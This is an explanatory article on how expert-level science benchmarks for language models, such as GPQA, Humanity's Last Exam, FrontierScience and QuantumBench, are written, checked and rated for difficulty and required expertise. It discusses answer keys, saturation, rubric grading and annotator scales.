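# How expert-level science benchmarks for language models are built and how their questions are rated for difficulty and expertise

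## What makes a science question expert-level?

An expert-level science benchmark is a fixed set of questions that require a trained scientist's knowledge of subjects such as physics, chemistry and biology. AI companies and independent testers count how many questions each language model, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answers correctly, and use the results to compare models and track progress from year to year. The best known benchmarks are GPQA (2023), short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", Humanity's Last Exam (2025) and FrontierScience (2025). QuantumBench (2025) is smaller and covers only quantum science.

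"Expert-level" has no settled meaning. Some people use it for questions that experts wrote, others for questions that only experts can answer. Specialists also disagree about the academic level of the questions. *QuantumBench* (Minami, Ishigaki and colleagues, 2025) describes GPQA as a standard for assessing doctoral-level competence. *QMBench* (2025), a benchmark for research on quantum materials, describes GPQA's questions as mainly at the level of coursework rather than research. Both descriptions can be fair, since graduate coursework is already too difficult for most people.

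### Items, answer keys and the guessing floor

A benchmark consists of items, each of which is a question and its answer key, the answer that the benchmark counts as correct. A model's accuracy is the share of items on which its answer matches the key. If the key is wrong, a model that gives the true answer loses the point. Most published GPQA scores are for its 198-item Diamond subset, where each item is worth about half a percentage point.

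Multiple choice puts a floor under accuracy. A model that picks at random among *k* options gets 1/*k* of the items right on average, which is 25% with the four options of GPQA and 12.5% with the eight of QuantumBench. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *p* of the items and guesses blindly on the rest. Its expected accuracy *A* is then

*A* = *p* + (1 − *p*)/*k*

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA when the benchmark came out in November 2023. If GPT-4 either knew an answer or guessed at random among the four options, it knew about 19% of the answers. The same score on an eight-option test would mean it knew about 30%. This assumption is crude because it ignores partial knowledge. A test-taker who can rule out two of four options will guess right half the time.

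A model can score below the 25% expected from random guessing on GPQA Diamond if it formats its answers badly, because some testers, such as the research group Epoch AI, give no credit for an answer in the wrong format. Luck also typically moves a guesser's score about three points from 25% over the 198 four-option questions. At the bottom of Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a leaderboard of 138 entries from a testing company, a model named Laguna M.1 has 27.0%, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, has 30.6%.

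When a model has to write its own answer, guessing gets it almost no points, so 30% on such a test is a better result than 30% on the multiple-choice GPQA, other things being equal. "Accuracy" can also mean something other than matching an answer key. In the research part of FrontierScience, a second language model grades each long answer against a ten-point rubric, and a score of 25% means that a quarter of the attempts scored at least seven points, the threshold for success.

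### Difficulty and required expertise

A science question can be hard to answer because it requires expertise or because its solution is long and easy to get wrong. For example, a question might ask for the current through one resistor in a circuit with five loops, three batteries and a dozen resistors of different sizes. It needs little expertise, because anyone who did well in school physics can understand it and knows how to start. But it is difficult, because the solution takes five simultaneous equations and one wrong sign makes the answer wrong.

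A question can require considerable expertise and still be trivial for a specialist. One example is the question of what a mutation in the gene *unc-22* does to the nematode *C. elegans*. A geneticist who studies the species will answer at once that it makes the worm twitch. An excellent physicist will probably not understand the question, and careful reasoning will not lead the physicist to the answer.

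In many real questions, difficulty and required expertise go together because research topics tend to involve long calculations. They are still worth separating, since a wrong answer to the circuit question suggests a slip or a failure to carry through a long calculation, while a wrong answer to the worm question suggests a missing fact. QuantumBench rates difficulty and required expertise on separate scales, so a one-line question on string theory can be rated low on difficulty and high on expertise.

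FrontierScience is divided in nearly the same way. One part has problems in the style of the international science olympiads, which are contests for school students. The other has subproblems from research, each of which should take a scientist at least three to five hours. GPT-5.2, the strongest model that Wang and colleagues tested, scored 77% on the olympiad problems and 25% on the research problems. The effect of expertise on this gap can't be isolated, because the research problems are also longer, more open-ended and graded differently, with a rubric.

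HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, allows a cleaner comparison of reasoning and knowledge. It has 500 items of each kind, all in the same open-answer format. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both got 78% of the reasoning items right, but 58% and 50% of the knowledge items, respectively. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* specifies that the models worked without tools, so they could not look anything up.

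The distinction between reasoning and knowledge questions does not quite match the one between difficulty and expertise, because a reasoning question can also require expert knowledge. Still, a gap of 20 points or more, with 500 questions of each type, is much too large to be due to chance. The leading models seem to lose more points on this benchmark from missing knowledge than from failed reasoning, though the reverse might well be true of a human specialist with a good library.

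### Difficult for whom?

So far, "difficult" has meant that somebody judged a question difficult. Rated difficulty is how hard annotators judge an item to be, usually after reading it and perhaps its solution. Observed difficulty is how hard the item proves to be when people or models try it, measured by the share who answer it correctly. Observed difficulty is always specific to a stated group of test-takers, whereas annotators can rate an item before anyone has taken the test.

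Accuracy on GPQA depends heavily on who answers the questions. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* reports that experts with PhDs scored 65%, while skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, even though they could use the web. GPT-4 scored 39%, close to the outsiders' result, and GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% on the Diamond subset. An outsider may also be an accomplished scientist in another field. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, points out that the cross-checking behind GPQA revealed how hard its chemistry questions are for physicists.

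A human baseline is the accuracy of a stated group of people on the same items as the models, and its description should specify the items as carefully as the group. Testers often quote 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts beside Diamond scores, but these figures fit the wider GPQA set better. According to Vals AI, Diamond contains only questions that the expert validators answered correctly and at most one of three non-experts did. Under that rule, the non-experts who checked the questions cannot average above a third on Diamond, and the experts who checked them should be close to 100%. Wang and colleagues use another expert figure, 70%.

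The items that are hard for models are not always the same ones that are hard for people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) collects 544 prompts that people find easy but leading models sometimes get wrong. In one, the model has to look at a picture and count the coffee mugs that give off no steam. The best five of 18 models got between 96% and 98% right on single attempts, but their average fell to 85.8% when credit depended on consistent success across a family of four related prompts.

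Judged by the single-attempt figure and the 96% that the best models reach on GPQA Diamond, counting mugs is roughly as hard for these models as graduate chemistry. No human annotator would rate the two as equally difficult. The comparison is loose because the tests differ in format and most of the failures in *Humanity's First Exam* come from reading images, which GPQA does not involve. Still, it is enough to show that human judgements of difficulty can't be assumed to hold for models.

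A description of a question as hard for leading language models also needs a date, because the leading models change. A GPQA item that was hard for them in 2023 is now easy for them, though the people who struggled with it then would probably still struggle with it.

### From exam questions to saturation

That shift has driven the development of these benchmarks. The early general tests looked like exams. MMLU, from 2020, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, some as basic as elementary mathematics. As models improved, MMLU-Pro (2024) made guessing less likely to succeed by raising the number of options from four to ten, which Minami and colleagues describe as a way to demand more reasoning. GPQA had meanwhile taken a different approach, using questions written by specialists that are narrow enough that a clever outsider usually fails even with a search engine.

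GPQA held out longer than most. Epoch AI recorded these scores on the Diamond subset:

| Model | Release of the version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | 35% |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 47% |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 49% |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 60% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 87% |

The jump in September 2024 came with the first of OpenAI's o1 models, which are reasoning models that work through a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Burnham notes that scores on some mathematics benchmarks rose to near the maximum as soon as o1 arrived, but scores on GPQA did not. He says GPQA became saturated in the winter of 2025, two years after its release, meaning that leading models scored so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer distinguished them.

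Two successors to GPQA appeared in 2025. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 items across mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, and its makers hoped it would be the last closed-ended academic test anyone needed. OpenAI released FrontierScience in December. In their January 2026 paper on it, Wang and colleagues say they built it partly because GPQA scores had risen from 39% for GPT-4 to 92% for GPT-5.2. They wanted original problems, and they did not use short answers in the research part.

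During 2026, testers stopped using GPQA one after another. In May, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called it "clearly saturated" and said the same of benchmarks built like it, from text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can do in several hours. Vals AI stopped running GPQA on new models. On September 4, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from the index it uses to rank models, and in October the company replaced Humanity's Last Exam with HLE-Diamond there.

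The highest recent GPQA Diamond score is 96.4%, which Google's Gemini 4 Argon achieved in a test Epoch AI ran in October 2026, according to LLM Reference's *GPQA*. Artificial Analysis recorded 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra, a difference of a fifth of one item. Epoch AI puts the standard error of its GPQA scores, the typical size of the chance variation in them, at around two to three points, so these scores don't show which model is better. Each model has about seven items left to gain.

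The rankings have become less useful as a result. In the table that Vals AI froze on September 1, the top 21 models are within four points of one another. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a model from February, is first. Claude Fable 5.1 is two points lower and tied for seventh, although three days later it led Artificial Analysis's much broader index.

Much larger differences can be hidden in the same way. On GPQA Diamond, LLM Reference lists GPT-6 Astra at 95.8%, from Epoch AI's run, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 94.2%. Those scores are only 1.6 points apart, but on HLE-Diamond the gap was 27 points, with Artificial Analysis measuring 64% for GPT-6 Astra and 37% for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

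## How are the questions written and checked?

The hardest part of writing an expert-level question is often finding someone who can check it. Very few people can confirm the answer to a question about the tail muscles of hummingbirds, for example. The four main benchmarks use different methods to deal with this problem, which affects how far their answer keys can be trusted and which parts of science their questions cover.

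### Experts write, other experts answer

*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes how GPQA's makers checked their questions by having two groups of people try to answer them. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 questions. The first group to try them was other experts, who held a PhD in the field or were working on one. The second was highly skilled people from outside the field, who could use the web freely and spent an average of over half an hour on each question.

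When an expert gets a question wrong, the expert may have made a mistake, the question may be ambiguous, or the answer key may be wrong. If the outsiders find the right answer after half an hour of searching, the question probably doesn't require expert knowledge.

A question entered the Diamond subset only if both experts got it right and most of the outsiders did not. Two people who guess blindly among four options will both hit the key only one time in 16. Agreement between two experts and the author is therefore good evidence that the key is right, unless all three share a misconception. Luck plays a larger part on the outsiders' side. Suppose that three outsiders know nothing about a question and guess. The chance that at most one of them hits the key is

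0.75³ + 3 × 0.25 × 0.75² ≈ 0.84

so the rule drops about one in six of the questions that it is meant to keep.

Zollicoffer and colleagues call Diamond the hardest subset of GPQA. That is true for non-experts, but its selection rule also drops every question that either of the two experts got wrong. Some of those questions were presumably flawed, and others may have been the hardest for specialists.

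### An open call with prize money

For Humanity's Last Exam, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI invited specialists to submit questions. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report in *Humanity's Last Exam* that nearly 1,000 people contributed, from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries. Most were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Most of the 2,500 public questions therefore won no prize, but anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper.

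Contributors had to submit the question, its answer, a detailed rationale, the subject, and their own name and institution. The answer had to be short and beyond dispute among specialists. The answer to the hummingbird question, for example, is the number of paired tendons that a small bone near the tail supports. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, with at least five options, and around 14% include an image the model has to understand. Contributors could draw on their own unpublished research. The organisers ruled out open-ended questions, matters of opinion and anything related to weapons of mass destruction.

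Human reviewers with graduate degrees in their fields saw only the roughly 13,000 questions that several leading models had already answered incorrectly. In the first round, each question got one to three reviews, which scored it and told its writer how to improve it. Many of the reviewers' instructions concerned wording. Questions about law had to include a date, such as "as of 2024", unusual jargon had to be explained, and numerical answers could have at most two or three decimals. Reviewers were to give a zero to any question that asked for a proof or an explanation, because the organisers had no good way to grade the answers.

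For the second round, the organisers chose the reviewers who had given the most thorough feedback. These reviewers could see the earlier comments when they graded the questions again, and the organisers gave final approval. One aim was to remove questions that were artificially difficult, such as a huge calculation that a model gets wrong only because it has no calculator.

Reviewers did not have to work through long solutions, so a question could pass both rounds even if only its author had solved it. Phan and colleagues tried to make up for this with further checks. Before the release, expert reviewers audited two samples of 300 questions, and the questions' authors could reply to their objections. After the release, the organisers invited the public to report errors, and students from leading American universities solved a sample of questions in full. When a student thought a question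 was wrong, the student discussed it with its author and the organisers until they all agreed.

The organisers also tested whether the answers were on the web. They gave models the same questions with and without a search tool, and flagged any question that a model got right only when it could search. A person then reviewed each flagged question and removed it if the answer was easy to find. The leading models scored about the same after these removals, which suggests that easily searchable questions had not inflated their scores much.

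### Commissioned problems

OpenAI worked with far fewer writers on FrontierScience. The Olympiad problems came from 42 former international olympiad medalists or national team coaches, who held 108 medals in total. The research problems came from 45 doctoral candidates, postdoctoral researchers and professors, who wrote about their own specialities. Wang and colleagues also asked every writer for a full solution and notes on the problem's difficulty and any earlier work that had inspired it.

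Each problem goes through four stages, which OpenAI calls creation, review, resolution and revision. After the writer creates a problem, at least one other expert in the subject reviews the question, answer and solution. Research problems get at least two reviews because they are open-ended and harder to grade. If the writer and a reviewer disagree, they must resolve the disagreement or drop the problem. After any revisions, experts in each subject review the whole collection again.

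Each Olympiad answer has to be a number, a formula or, in biology, a short phrase. For example, one biology problem describes two experiments on human cells and asks what mainly controls how the cells splice the RNA of a certain gene. The answer is "RNA polymerase elongation rate". Questions with definite answers like these are easier to write in physics and chemistry, so the Olympiad part has fewer biology problems.

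Writers could start from a known problem or a published idea, but they had to turn it into something new, and reviewers checked for overlap with existing work. OpenAI ended up with over 500 Olympiad problems and over 200 research problems. Experts chose 100 of the Olympiad problems and 60 of the research problems for publication. The company kept the rest private to watch for contamination, which is when a model has seen the test questions during training. A contaminated model should do better on the public problems than on the private ones. But the experts did not choose the public problems at random, so the two sets may also differ in difficulty. A gap that is much larger for one model than for others would be a more useful sign of contamination.

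### A pass mark of seven

Each research problem has its own ten-point rubric, a list of things that a good answer should contain, with a pass mark of seven.

OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) includes part of the rubric for a problem on phthalocyanines, a family of ring-shaped dye molecules. One of the ten points is for describing a reaction in which four small units link up. An answer gets the full point if it also explains how the size of the positive ion in the mixture, such as sodium or caesium, affects whether the units form a group of four or close directly into a ring. It gets half a point if it mentions the reaction without explaining this.

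Suppose two answers each earn six points on the rest of the rubric. The one that explains the role of the ion gets 7 points and passes, while the other gets 6.5, fails, and adds nothing to the model's score. In the extreme case, a model whose answers all earned 6.5 would score 0% and a model whose answers all earned 7 would score 100%. A small improvement in a model's answers can therefore raise its score sharply if many of them are just below the pass mark. Wang and colleagues mention the average number of points as an alternative measure, which would put the two models only five percentage points apart.

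The pass mark also makes small grading errors matter. If the grader, GPT-5, gives 6.5 to an answer that deserves a 7, the answer fails. Wang and colleagues found no meaningful difference between its judgements and those of people using the same rubric, but they still consider a rubric less objective than comparing two numbers. They averaged over 30 attempts at each problem, which evens out random errors but not a consistent tendency to be too strict or too generous.

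*Xpertbench* (2026), from the Chinese technology company ByteDance, contains 1,346 professional tasks in fields such as law, finance and engineering. Most tasks have 15 to 40 checkpoints, and the grader marks each one true or false, with no half points. This makes each decision simpler but requires far more writing, so ByteDance had language models draft the checkpoints from an expert's reference answer. Experts then rewrote them and gave each a weight from 1 to 10, and at least one other expert reviewed the result.

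When OpenAI released FrontierScience, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored one point below GPT-5.2's 77% on the Olympiad part. GPT-5 tied with GPT-5.2 on the research part and beat the newer GPT-5.1, which surprised Wang and colleagues. Letting GPT-5.2 reason longer raised its score from 67.5% to 77.1% on the Olympiad part and from 18% to 25% on the research part.

Scores on the research part rose during the first half of 2026. In May, the top entry in Wizwand's *Scientific research reasoning on FrontierScience Research*, a page that collects published results, was ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro, with 33.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 had 23.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 20%. LLM Stats' *FrontierScience Research* lists Meta's Muse Spark at 38.3%. With only 60 questions, gaps of a few points mean little. Even if a model got the same score on a question every time, the choice of questions would give a result of 25% a standard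 error of up to 5.6 points.

The highest score, from April, is 53.3% by EvoMaster, an agent system, which is software that directs a model through a task in many steps. EvoMaster ran on GPT-5.4, as did another agent system, OpenClaw, which scored 18.3% according to Wizwand's *Scientific Research on FrontierScience Research track*. The same model thus scored well above and well below GPT-5.2's 25%, depending on the agent software. OpenAI's own tests used models without web browsing, so the agents' scores may not be comparable with the release scores. All of these results predate GPT-6 Astra, and the current leading models would probably do better.

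### Homework from quantum physics courses

Minami and colleagues found only 64 questions on quantum mechanics in GPQA, too few to test a model on the whole of quantum science. For QuantumBench, they collected questions that lecturers had already written for their students. They used 15 free online courses and textbooks: 13 courses from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), one from Delft University of Technology and a chemistry textbook from LibreTexts. These came with assignments, exams and the instructors' solutions. They kept 769 questions that had a single, clearly defined answer.

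The number of questions varied widely by source. MIT's courses supplied 657 of the 769 questions, or 85%. Three of those courses, on introductory quantum physics, optics and optical communication, supplied 370, nearly half of the benchmark. Another, on computational quantum mechanics, supplied two.

Homework questions often depend on earlier material, such as a symbol defined in a previous lecture or an earlier part of the same exercise. Minami and colleagues added the missing definitions and notation by hand, with help from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which they also used to look for ambiguities and gaps. They also sorted the questions by content, because a course's title may not describe its exercises well. For instance, they had listed the optical communication course under photonics, and it supplied 118 questions, but only 57 questions in the whole benchmark were labeled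 photonics.

The wrong options had to be new because the original exercises were mostly not multiple choice. Each question has seven, which people selected and edited to reflect mistakes that a student might make, such as a wrong sign, a misreading of the question or an error halfway through the calculation. One optics question is about a Lloyd mirror, in which light from a slit reaches a screen both directly and by reflection, producing bright and dark stripes. The slit is 1 mm above the mirror, the screen is 1 m away and the wavelength is 500 nm. The reflected light seems to come from a second slit 1 mm below the mirror, so the two sources are 2 mm apart. The spacing of the stripes is the wavelength times the distance to the screen, divided by the separation of the sources:

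(500 × 10⁻⁹ m × 1 m) / (2 × 10⁻³ m) = 0.25 mm

A student who takes the separation to be 1 mm gets 0.50 mm, which is one of the wrong options. Another is 250 mm, which results from an error of a factor of a thousand. Options like these make the question harder than eight random numbers would, because a test-taker who makes a common mistake will find the resulting answer on the list and have no reason to check it. They can also help a test-taker who has no idea how to start. Anyone who has seen a stripe pattern of this kind can rule out 250 mm and 500 mm as implausibly wide.

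### What each method costs

| Benchmark | Who writes | Who checks | Guard against copied or findable answers | Limit on coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Specialists in three sciences | Other specialists and skilled outsiders, by answering | Outsiders search the web | Three sciences, multiple choice only |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Nearly 1,000 contributors | One to three reviewers, then organisers and selected reviewers | Originality rules, search test, private questions | Short, undisputed answers only |
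| FrontierScience | 42 medalists or coaches, 45 scientists | One or more peers, then a final expert review | New problems, private questions | 160 public questions, text only |
| QuantumBench | University lecturers | The benchmark's makers, with a model's help | Rewritten questions, new wrong options | One field, mostly algebra |

GPQA's check is the most demanding because the experts had to find the answers themselves, whereas reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierScience could read the author's solution. Following a solution is easier than producing one. A reader who already knows the intended answer may also overlook an ambiguity in the question that an expert without the answer is more likely to run into.

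Checking Humanity's Last Exam this way would take a lot of time and people. If three outsiders each spent half an hour on every one of its 2,500 public questions, they would need 3,750 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. The organisers would also have to find two independent experts for every question, in more than a hundred subjects that include classical ballet and marine biology. They chose to cover many subjects and check the questions less thoroughly. They could combine the two approaches by having experts answer a random sample of the questions, which would show how common errors are but leave most of them in place.

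The benchmarks also define an original question differently. GPQA's outsiders tested whether a person could find the answer online, which gives little evidence of whether a model had been trained on the same material. FrontierScience's writers had to produce new problems, but a new problem can still have an answer that follows easily from a published paper. A question also stops being new once its makers publish it. The private questions in Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierScience are useful because they can remain unseen after the public ones have spread across the web.

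QuantumBench has the weakest protection against contamination. The lecturers' exercises and solutions were online long before the benchmark existed, and one of the optics courses dates from 2009. Language models learn from web pages, so many have probably seen some of this material. The rewriting and the new options make it harder to recall an answer word for word, but a model that remembers the solution can still pick the right option. But by reusing course material, Minami and colleagues got several hundred questions that lecturers had set for real students, and didn't have to pay specialists to write them.

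The choice of writers largely determines which subjects a benchmark covers. The research part of FrontierScience follows the specialities of the 45 scientists who wrote it. Its 60 public questions are split equally between physics, chemistry and biology, so each question is worth five points of its subject's score. QuantumBench is larger, with 769 questions, but reflects what lecturers tend to set as homework. Three quarters of its questions require algebra, and only 50 test conceptual understanding without any calculation.

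## What scales do annotators use for difficulty and expertise?

The course a question comes from gives only a rough idea of its difficulty, because lecturers set homework to suit their own students. The most direct way to measure difficulty would be to have physicists answer all 769 questions in QuantumBench. Minami and colleagues wanted such a human baseline, but recruiting experts in every subfield was not feasible. Instead, three researchers in quantum science rated the questions for both difficulty and required expertise.

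### QuantumBench's two scales

The difficulty scale has five levels, from trivial to challenging:

| Difficulty | Criterion |
|---|---|
| 1 | The correct answer comes immediately |
| 2 | The solution is obvious and the calculations are simple |
| 3 | The solution comes to mind quickly, but the steps are somewhat tedious |
| 4 | Finding the solution takes some thought, or the solution is obvious but considerably tedious |
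| 5 | The solution is not easy to identify |

The expertise scale has four, from high school to PhD:

| Expertise | Criterion |
|---|---|
| 1 | The question is elementary, and non-specialists can understand it |
| 2 | People who have studied physics can understand it |
| 3 | Understanding it requires having read technical texts in the field |
| 4 | Only experts who do research in the field can understand it |

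The difficulty scale covers two kinds of work, finding a method and carrying it out. At levels 1 to 3 the method is never very hard to find, and the levels differ mainly in how tedious the calculation is. Level 5 depends only on the difficulty of finding the method, so a question with an obvious method can be rated 4 at most, however long the calculation. The circuit with five loops and a dozen resistors would be a 3 or a 4, depending on what the annotator considers "considerably" tedious. A short question that requires a clever idea can also be a 4. When a model fails on level 4 questions, you therefore can't tell from the label whether it didn't find the method or made mistakes in carrying it out.

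The expertise rating depends on who can understand a question, not on who can solve it. For example, a high school student can understand Fermat's last theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. That makes it a 1 for expertise, even though mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it. Similarly, anyone can understand the question of why gold is yellow, but the full answer involves quantum mechanics and relativity.

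Most scientists can't understand the questions at the other end of the scale. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a paper on mathematical discovery with AI, describes a problem from FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of advanced mathematics. Even mathematicians can't understand the problem unless they are experts in analytic and algebraic number theory. It would get a 4 for expertise based only on the knowledge needed to understand the question.

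Rating who can understand a question is practical because an annotator can usually tell from the vocabulary and notation whether the question belongs in an introductory course, without working out the answer. However, the scale underrates plainly worded questions whose solutions need advanced theory.

No question in QuantumBench ended up at difficulty 5 or expertise 4. The absence of expertise 4 was almost inevitable, because the questions come from homework that lecturers write for students who are not yet researchers. A problem that only researchers could understand would be useless to those students, even in a course on string theory.

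### From three ratings to one label

The three annotators all co-wrote the QuantumBench paper. They met before they started, worked from a written guideline and discussed irregular cases as they came up. They could skip questions on topics outside their expertise. The final label for each question is the median of its ratings.

If the three annotators rate a question 2, 3 and 4, its label is 3. Ratings of 2, 3 and 5 also give 3, so one unusually severe annotator can't raise the label alone. For the same reason, a question with three ratings gets a label of 5 only if at least two annotators choose 5. One annotator may well have given some 5s that don't appear in the final labels.

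When an annotator skips a question, the median can fall between two levels. If the other two choose 2 and 3, for example, the usual median is 2.5. Minami and colleagues give no rule for this case. The question could become a 3 by rounding up or a 2 by taking the lower rating. The choice of software could also affect the label, because Python's built-in rounding function turns 2.5 into 2 but 3.5 into 4. The results are reported by whole level, so any half levels must have been rounded or dropped. Most of the labels are 2 or 3, which suggests that 2.5 was the most common half level, if there were any.

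If two annotators give ratings of 2 and 4, the label is 3, which neither of them chose. If two of the three annotators abstain, the label is one person's opinion. This could apply to some QuantumBench questions, since the paper's chart of the ratings includes every question that at least one annotator rated.

A rule for doubtful cases can be simple. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a separate collection of unsolved problems, launched in July 2026, which an editorial board sorted into four tiers of importance. When more than one tier seemed plausible, the board chose the lower one, because it would be disappointing to downgrade a problem after an AI had solved it. QuantumBench could have used a rule that picks either the lower or the higher rating, as long as readers knew which.

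It makes sense to let annotators skip questions, because people who don't know a field can't easily judge how much reasoning its problems require. In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a former silver medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad reports lacking the background knowledge for most of the FrontierMath example problems, and therefore being unable to tell how much reasoning they would take for someone who had it.

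But skipping may also make questions look easier than they are. In *FAQs for Subjective Ratings (MOHs)*, a forum post, a rater of olympiad problems says they published ratings only for problems they had solved. These ratings were 4.5 points lower than those of another rater, Evan Chen. When the rater tried rating problems they hadn't solved, the ratings averaged 6.7 points higher than Chen's.

This is one person's experience with contest mathematics, and the QuantumBench annotators skipped topics they didn't know rather than problems they couldn't solve. A similar bias still seems likely, because the annotators who agree to rate string theory questions are probably those most familiar with string theory.

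### Grading the Lloyd mirror question

The optics question about the stripes from a Lloyd mirror, which has the answer 0.25 mm, is a good test of the wording. The grades below are illustrative, not the benchmark's own labels.

An annotator who treats the reflection as a second slit can get the answer in one line. The solution is obvious and the calculation is simple, so the difficulty is 2.

The question also supplies a formula for the light wave, and another annotator might assume that the test-taker is meant to use it. Let *x*₀ be the height of the slit, *L* the distance to the screen, λ the wavelength and *k* = 2π/λ. Apart from terms that are the same everywhere on the screen, the direct wave arrives at height *x* with the phase *k*(*x* − *x*₀)²/2*L*, and the reflected wave with the phase *k*(*x* + *x*₀)²/2*L*. Subtracting one from the other leaves 2*kxx*₀/*L*. The next bright stripe appears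 where this difference has grown by 2π, so the spacing Δ*x* satisfies

2*kx*₀Δ*x*/*L* = 2π, which gives Δ*x* = λ*L*/2*x*₀ = 0.25 mm

The method still comes to mind quickly, but the steps are somewhat tedious, so this annotator chooses 3. Both grades are reasonable because the annotators have different solutions in mind, and the one who knows the shortcut finds the question easier. The difficulty rating therefore partly reflects expertise, even though expertise has its own scale.

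An expertise rating of 2 seems right. The question explains what the mirror does and where the stripes come from, so a patient reader with no physics could follow much of it, but would get stuck at the wave formula and the phrase "paraxial approximation", which a physics student would recognise. The question might be a 1 without the formula, although the shortest solution doesn't use the formula. If three annotators chose 2, 2 and 3 for difficulty and all chose 2 for expertise, both labels would be 2.

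In a published question on quantum field theory, the test-taker has to decide which of three expressions involving a Dirac spinor are Lorentz invariant. A Dirac spinor is the mathematical object that describes particles such as electrons, and an expression is Lorentz invariant if it has the same value for observers moving at different constant speeds. Most people who have never read a textbook on the subject won't understand the notation, so the question's expertise rating should be 3. A reader who has studied one will probably remember that only the expression combining the left-handed and right-handed parts of the spinor is invariant, so for that reader the difficulty is 1 or 2, no higher than for the question about the stripes on the screen.

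### One score for everything

The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam did not rate difficulty separately. In the first round, they gave each question a single score from 0 to 5, which Phan and colleagues define roughly as follows:

| Score | Meaning in the first round |
|---|---|
| 0 | Discard: out of scope, unoriginal, spam or not good enough |
| 1 | Needs major revisions, or is too easy |
| 2 | Borderline difficulty and expertise, with some revisions needed |
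| 3 | Challenging enough, but the knowledge is neither graduate-level nor complex |
| 4 | Graduate-level knowledge, or challenging enough |
| 5 | Top-notch and perfect |

These scores mix difficulty, expertise and the quality of the writing. Under the instructions, reviewers give a 1 to any question that isn't in English, so an excellent algebraic geometry problem written in French would start with the same score as a very easy one in English. "Challenging enough" appears under both 3 and 4, so a reviewer could give either score to a hard puzzle that needs no graduate training. Reviewers could also mark themselves as unsure.

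The second round used a scale from 0 to 6. A 6 was for excellent questions at graduate or research level, with a looser standard for the humanities and trivia. A 4 was for questions that were uninteresting or that at least one model had answered correctly.

Both scales suited their purpose of deciding which questions to improve, accept or throw away. They also had to be quick to use, since a review took an estimated three to five minutes. But an average of these scores would be a poor measure of difficulty, because a hard question with bad formatting and an easy question with good formatting can both get middling scores.

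The reviewers also treated tedium differently from Minami and colleagues. In the second round, calculations that were hard only without a calculator belonged at 3, together with other easy questions that models had failed. On QuantumBench's scale, an obvious but very long calculation is a 4 out of 5. Tedium is a legitimate source of difficulty for testing whether a model will get a long derivation right, but it is less interesting for finding the limits of the model's scientific understanding.

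### Separate scores for science and engineering

*AInsteinBench* (Duston, Xin and colleagues, 2025), a ByteDance benchmark, comes closer to QuantumBench's approach. It consists of 244 programming tasks from six scientific software packages, in fields such as quantum chemistry and the simulation of black holes. Ten experts with PhDs rated the tasks on two five-point scales. Scientific depth is the minimum scientific knowledge that a person needs to understand and complete the task, while engineering difficulty is about the programming:

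| Score | Scientific depth | Engineering difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No specialised knowledge | Copying code or changing a parameter |
| 2 | Basic undergraduate knowledge | Simple, local changes |
| 3 | Advanced undergraduate understanding | Nontrivial logic within one component |
| 4 | Graduate coursework or similar research exposure | Coordinated changes to several functions or files |
| 5 | Research-level expertise | Large changes that require understanding the architecture |

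Scientific depth covers completing the task as well as understanding it, so this scale would catch the question about gold that QuantumBench's expertise scale misses. Its top three levels separate advanced undergraduates, graduate students and active researchers, whereas QuantumBench's level 3 covers everyone who has read technical texts in the field.

One AInsteinBench task shows why it is useful to score scientific depth and engineering difficulty separately. Qiskit, a package for quantum computing, sometimes returned an operation with the wrong sign. The software was converting a matrix into a form in which the matrix and its negative look identical, so the sign was lost. The fix is a short check that compares both versions with the target. A rater might reasonably give this task a 5 for depth and a 2 for engineering, because almost all the work is understanding why the sign disappears.

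A weakness of the procedure is that the experts also looked at samples of models' attempts before rating the tasks. This can help them notice obstacles that are not apparent from the task description. But an expert who has just seen a model fail may rate the task as harder for that reason, which would make models' worse performance on tasks rated as harder weaker evidence that the ratings are accurate.

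GPQA's ratings are simpler. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025) report in *Beyond the Singular* that two experts rated each question on a four-point scale, while MATH, a collection of high school competition problems, has five levels. With only two raters there is no middle rating to choose, so experts who differ by one level produce a half level, as two QuantumBench annotators do. Zhang and colleagues object to any single difficulty score because a question can be easy for one model and hard for another. They prefer to measure how often a particular model answers a question correctly over many attempts, which is a form of observed difficulty.

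### Solution path, education or time

To rate a question on a scale, annotators need something to compare it with. QuantumBench defines its difficulty levels by the solution path, the steps that lead from the question to the answer. This makes annotators think about what a solver has to do, and it works for questions from any field. Its weakness is that words such as "quickly" and "tedious" don't specify an amount of time or work, so each annotator has to set their own standard.

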